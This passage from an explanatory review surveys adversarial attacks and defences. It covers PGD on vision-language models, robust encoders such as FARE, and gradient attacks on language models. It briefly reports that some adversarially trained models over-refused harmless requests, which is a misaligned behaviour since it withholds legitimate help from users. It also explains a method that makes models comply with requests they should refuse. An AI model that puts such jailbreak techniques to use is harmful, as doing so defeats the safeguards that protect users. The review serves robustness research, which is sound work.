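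| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.1 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.61% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD at ε = 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| PGD at ε = 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

The recorded paths come from single runs without restarts, in which the two adversarially trained networks had average final losses of 0.388 and 0.440. Durgule argues against using the loss curve as a guide to robustness because these losses are close while the networks' robust accuracy differs by 60 percentage points. But the loss curves come from attacks at ε = 0.1, and the 60-point gap occurs at ε = 0.2. At ε = 0.1, robust accuracy differs by only 2.3 points, so we should expect similar loss curves. A fair test would compare the curves at ε = 0.2.

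The evidence on gradient direction is better. At the first step, the average cosine similarity between successive gradients was 0.758 for the network trained at ε = 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at ε = 0.2. The two networks were about equally robust at the limit used for these runs, so steadier gradients did not go with higher robustness, at least for this pair.

The number of steps before the first misclassification separated the networks more clearly, but partly because it overlaps with robust accuracy, which counts the images that survive all 20 steps. The accuracies in the table also imply that roughly 85% and 89% of the correctly classified images survive the stronger attack at ε = 0.1, so there was little difference between the two robust networks to detect. Failure times can show whether an attack succeeds early or late, but in this study they do not independently predict robustness.

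## The same iteration on vision-language and language models, 2023 to 2026

Researchers have also used PGD on models that produce text. Vision-language models take an image together with a written question or instruction. The image is still a list of numbers, so the attack needs only a new loss. Language models take only text, which PGD cannot change in small steps.

### From class scores to sentences

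Many of these studies attack LLaVA, an open vision-language model. Its image encoder turns a picture into embeddings, which are vectors that represent the picture's content. A projection layer converts these into the form in which the language model receives words, and the language model writes the answer. The encoder comes from CLIP, a model that learned from 400 million captioned images to give matching pictures and texts similar embeddings.

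Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, write the loss for a correct answer y, given an image x and a text prompt p, as

L = −Σ_t log P(y_t | y_1, …, y_{t−1}, x + δ, p)

The model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the loss is the sum of the tokens' cross-entropies. If the three tokens of "a red bus" have probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of 0.36 and a loss of 1.02. An untargeted attack raises this loss, while a targeted attack lowers the loss of a text the attacker chose. Backpropagation carries the gradient through the language model and the encoder to the pixels, and the attack then applies the same sign step and clipping as before.

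This surrogate loss matches the attacker's goal less closely than cross-entropy does in classification, because a picture has many correct descriptions. An attack can make "a red bus" very improbable while the model still outputs "a bus that is red".

Another loss is the squared distance between the embeddings of the attacked and original images, ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖², where φ is the encoder. Computing it requires neither a correct answer nor the language model. Its gradient is zero at the original image, where the distance is at its minimum, so the attack has to start at another point in the ball. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) attacks the encoder alone and reports much lower memory use and shorter running times, with strong results on several models.

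### A weak test of two open models

Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, ran untargeted PGD on LLaVA-1.5-13B and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision. They used 500 questions about photographs from the VQAv2 dataset and L-infinity limits (ε) from 2/255 to 255/255. The number of steps rose with ε, from 5 steps of about 0.5/255 to 30 steps of 16/255.

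| ε | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Llama 3.2 Vision |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.4% | 42.8% |
| 2/255 | 80.4% | 36.2% |
| 8/255 | 79.0% | 33.0% |
| 16/255 | 76.8% | 36.2% |
| 128/255 | 67.4% | 37.4% |
| 255/255 | 51.4% | 31.4% |

Fox and colleagues conclude that Llama 3.2 Vision is the more robust of the two relative to its clean accuracy, because it lost fewer points at large ε. The results hardly support this. At 128/255 and above, an attacker can erase the image. A model could still guess some answers from the question, but a good attack should lower accuracy far more than these did. Llama's accuracy was 32.4% at 4/255, lower than at 128/255. Its clean accuracy was also far below the 75.2% that Meta reports on the full dataset. Fox and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to implementation details such as the prompt format.

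The scoring was lenient too. An answer counted as correct if it contained a reference answer or formed part of one. If the code matches strings of letters rather than whole words, "I do not know" counts as correct when the reference answer is "no", because "not" and "know" both contain those letters.

### Stronger attacks and a robust encoder

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, got very different results on the 7B version of LLaVA-1.5, which has the same kind of encoder and a smaller language model. An attack at 2/255 reduced its VQAv2 accuracy from 74.5% to 2.9%, and one at 4/255 reduced it to 0.0%. The two studies are not directly comparable, and scoring probably accounts for some of the difference, since Schlarmann and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 75.5% for the 13B model, about 12 points lower than Fox and colleagues. But scoring is unlikely to explain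 why accuracy at 2/255 fell by about 72 points in *Robust CLIP* and only 7 in the study by Fox and colleagues.

The stronger attack works in stages:

1. Run Auto-PGD for 100 iterations against each of several correct answers, using half-precision arithmetic to save time.
2. After each run, stop attacking the images on which the model's score is already very low.
3. Attack the others again in single precision, starting from the best perturbation so far.
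4. For questions, also run targeted attacks towards irrelevant answers such as "Maybe".

The choice of attack greatly changed the measured robustness of OpenFlamingo, another vision-language model, with a robust encoder. With perturbations of up to 4/255, its accuracy on questions was 29.8% under an earlier single-precision attack and 21.4% under the staged attack. Its caption score on CIDEr, which measures agreement with human captions and can exceed 100, was 55.6 under the earlier attack and 21.7 under the staged one. The staged attack took 40 minutes on average, and the earlier one took more than five hours.

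To make the encoder robust, Schlarmann and colleagues trained it to keep the embedding of every attacked image close to the embedding that the original CLIP encoder gives the clean image:

minimise over φ the average of max ‖φ(x + δ) − φ_CLIP(x)‖², with δ in the ball

This method, called FARE, solves the inner problem with ten PGD steps of size 1/255. The training needs no labels and took two passes over ImageNet, about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP. The new encoder gives clean images almost the same embeddings as before, so it can replace the old one without retraining the language model.

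An earlier method, TeCoA, trains the encoder to classify attacked ImageNet images by comparing them with the names of the classes. Its loss depends only on the angle between embeddings, so training can change an embedding's length freely. LLaVA uses the length as well, and its clean performance suffers. The results for LLaVA-1.5-7B were:

| Encoder | Questions: clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | Captions: clean | 2/255 | 4/255 |
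|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.5% | 2.9% | 0.0% | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 63.2% | 41.0% | 31.7% | 88.3 | 50.9 | 35.3 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 71.7% | 34.9% | 23.0% | 109.9 | 53.6 | 31.0 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 68.3% | 40.7% | 30.5% | 102.4 | 57.1 | 40.9 |

On questions, FARE was about as robust as TeCoA at the same training limit and lost about half as much clean accuracy. It did better than TeCoA on captions in every column. The attacked scores come from 500 images per dataset, so gaps of about a point could be due to chance.

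Schlarmann and colleagues also tried to make LLaVA write six exact texts, testing each on 25 images. With the original encoder, Auto-PGD at 2/255 succeeded every time with 10,000 iterations but only 59.3% of the time with 500. Testing with 500 iterations, which is ample for an ordinary classifier, would therefore have considerably overestimated the model's robustness. With the FARE encoder trained at 4/255, all 150 attempts at that limit failed.

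Attacked images also transferred between models. Images made to attack OpenFlamingo reduced LLaVA's caption score to 25.5, although the two models have different language models and connecting layers. Both use the CLIP encoder, so the weakness seems to lie mostly there, which fits the success of attacks on the encoder alone.

### Results from 2026

Malik and colleagues argue that keeping a robust encoder close to CLIP's embeddings limits how robust it can become. They built LLaVA around encoders that already had large-scale adversarial training on images and text, then trained the connecting layer and the language model to fit. Under strong attacks, this raised caption scores by an average of 28 points and question-answering accuracy by 11.7% compared with encoders that replace CLIP directly. The method is less convenient than FARE because the rest of the model needs new training.

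They then adversarially trained the vision-language model itself. This added a further 1.9 points on captions and 4.3% on questions when the model started from a robust encoder, but it worsened both clean and attacked performance when the model started from ordinary CLIP.

Random changes to the image before it reached an undefended model raised performance under attack from near zero to about the level of the robust models. However, the attacker in this test knew the model's weights but not the random changes. Random resizing and padding had looked similarly strong on ImageNet until Athalye and colleagues attacked it using gradients averaged over random draws. *PDA* (2026), which presents a defence that relies on random paraphrasing and decomposition, acknowledges this problem and tests attacks aimed at the random components as well as ordinary PGD at limits from 2/255 to 8/255.

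*What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) tests a defence for LLaVA against a 300-step attack at 16/255 that tries to change how the model identifies one object. Raising the training limit from 4/255 to 16/255 increased accuracy on questions under attack from 36.3% to 79.4%, while clean accuracy fell only from 100.0% to 98.3%. An answer counts as correct if it identifies the original object. This is a narrower task than VQAv2, so the high figures do not mean that this model is more robust than the others.

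Robustness inside the perturbation ball may not help with other difficult images. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) reports that a robust version of CLIP did worse than the standard one on natural adversarial examples, which are images that are hard for a model even though their pixels have not been optimised to fool it.

### Why text is different

A language model looks up each token's embedding in a table. The gradient with respect to an embedding exists, but a step along it almost always produces a vector that corresponds to no token. An attacker who can only type text cannot use that vector.

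In *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024) replace each token with a list of probabilities, one for every token in the vocabulary. The model receives the average of the token embeddings, weighted by these probabilities. An ordinary token corresponds to a list with one probability equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. The allowed lists have non-negative entries that sum to 1, and together they form the probability simplex.

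Suppose the vocabulary is "cat", "dog" and "car", and a gradient step moves a token from (1, 0, 0) to (0.7, 0.4, −0.1). Projection subtracts the same number from every entry and sets negative results to zero, much like soft-thresholding under an L1 limit. Here, subtracting 0.05 gives (0.65, 0.35, 0), so the model receives a mixture of "cat" and "dog".

To return to real text, the attack picks the most probable token, which here is still "cat". The text is unchanged, so the attack gains nothing even if the mixture achieved the attacker's aim. When the token does change, its loss can still differ greatly from the mixture's. Geisler and colleagues therefore check the real text after every step and keep the best version. A second projection discourages spreading probability over many tokens, which keeps the mixture closer to real text.

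In one of their examples, these projections narrowed about 65,000 possible tokens at each position to about ten. The attack still sometimes needed many iterations to find better text, and Geisler and colleagues conclude that effective real tokens are much harder to find than effective mixtures of tokens. When used to make models comply with requests they should refuse, the method matched the results of a leading discrete search and was up to ten times as fast.

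*Controlled Text Generation as Continuous Optimization with Multiple Constraints* (2021) used this relaxation before the attack did, to generate text with chosen properties. The model receives the most probable token in the forward pass, but the gradient goes back to the probabilities, as in the backward-pass substitution that Athalye and colleagues used against image defences. The paper's update also avoids projection by multiplying each probability by a factor that depends on the gradient, then rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1.

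*Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026), which is about text generation rather than attacks, argues that Euclidean projection suits probabilities poorly because it treats a change from 0.50 to 0.51 like a change from 0 to 0.01, although the second makes an impossible token possible. However, the exact zeros that Euclidean projection produces are useful for an attack that must end on a single token.

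### Perturbing embeddings during training

An attack used only for training does not have to produce real text, so it can change token embeddings directly. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) add a perturbation δᵢ, of L2 length at most ε, to each token's embedding. The attack takes ten sign steps towards a harmful answer. Training then makes a safe answer more likely under the perturbation and the harmful one less likely. One of their two methods also trains on ordinary conversations to keep the model useful.

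They set ε at 0.05 to 0.1 relative to the average size of an embedding. A ball this small probably rarely contains another token's embedding, so robustness inside it does not guarantee robustness to changed text, and only experiments can show whether it helps.

Xhonneux and colleagues found that training on embeddings made five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters substantially more resistant to three attacks that use real text. In the best cases, every attack failed. They tested only 40 prompts because text attacks take so much computation, and 40 failures out of 40 are compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 7%.

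An earlier method that trains on attacked text needed about 128.5 times as many forward and backward passes as the newer method for each adversarial example, and 299 times as many over the whole training run. Models trained with the earlier method also often refused harmless requests. Earlier tests had missed this because they used the models' normal chat format when measuring safety but not when measuring usefulness.

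Later methods apply the perturbation in different places. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) describes work that perturbs the model's intermediate layers instead of its input embeddings. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that MixAT, a 2025 method, combines embedding attacks with some attacks on real text, and that this improves on embedding attacks alone with a similar running time.

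Theory offers some support for the idea that robustness from training on perturbed embeddings carries over to attacks on text. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) studies a simplified attention model that learns from examples in its prompt. The model is trained against perturbed embeddings and then tested against attacks on the original inputs. But those inputs are also continuous vectors, so the analysis doesn't account for the discreteness that makes real text hard to attack with gradients.
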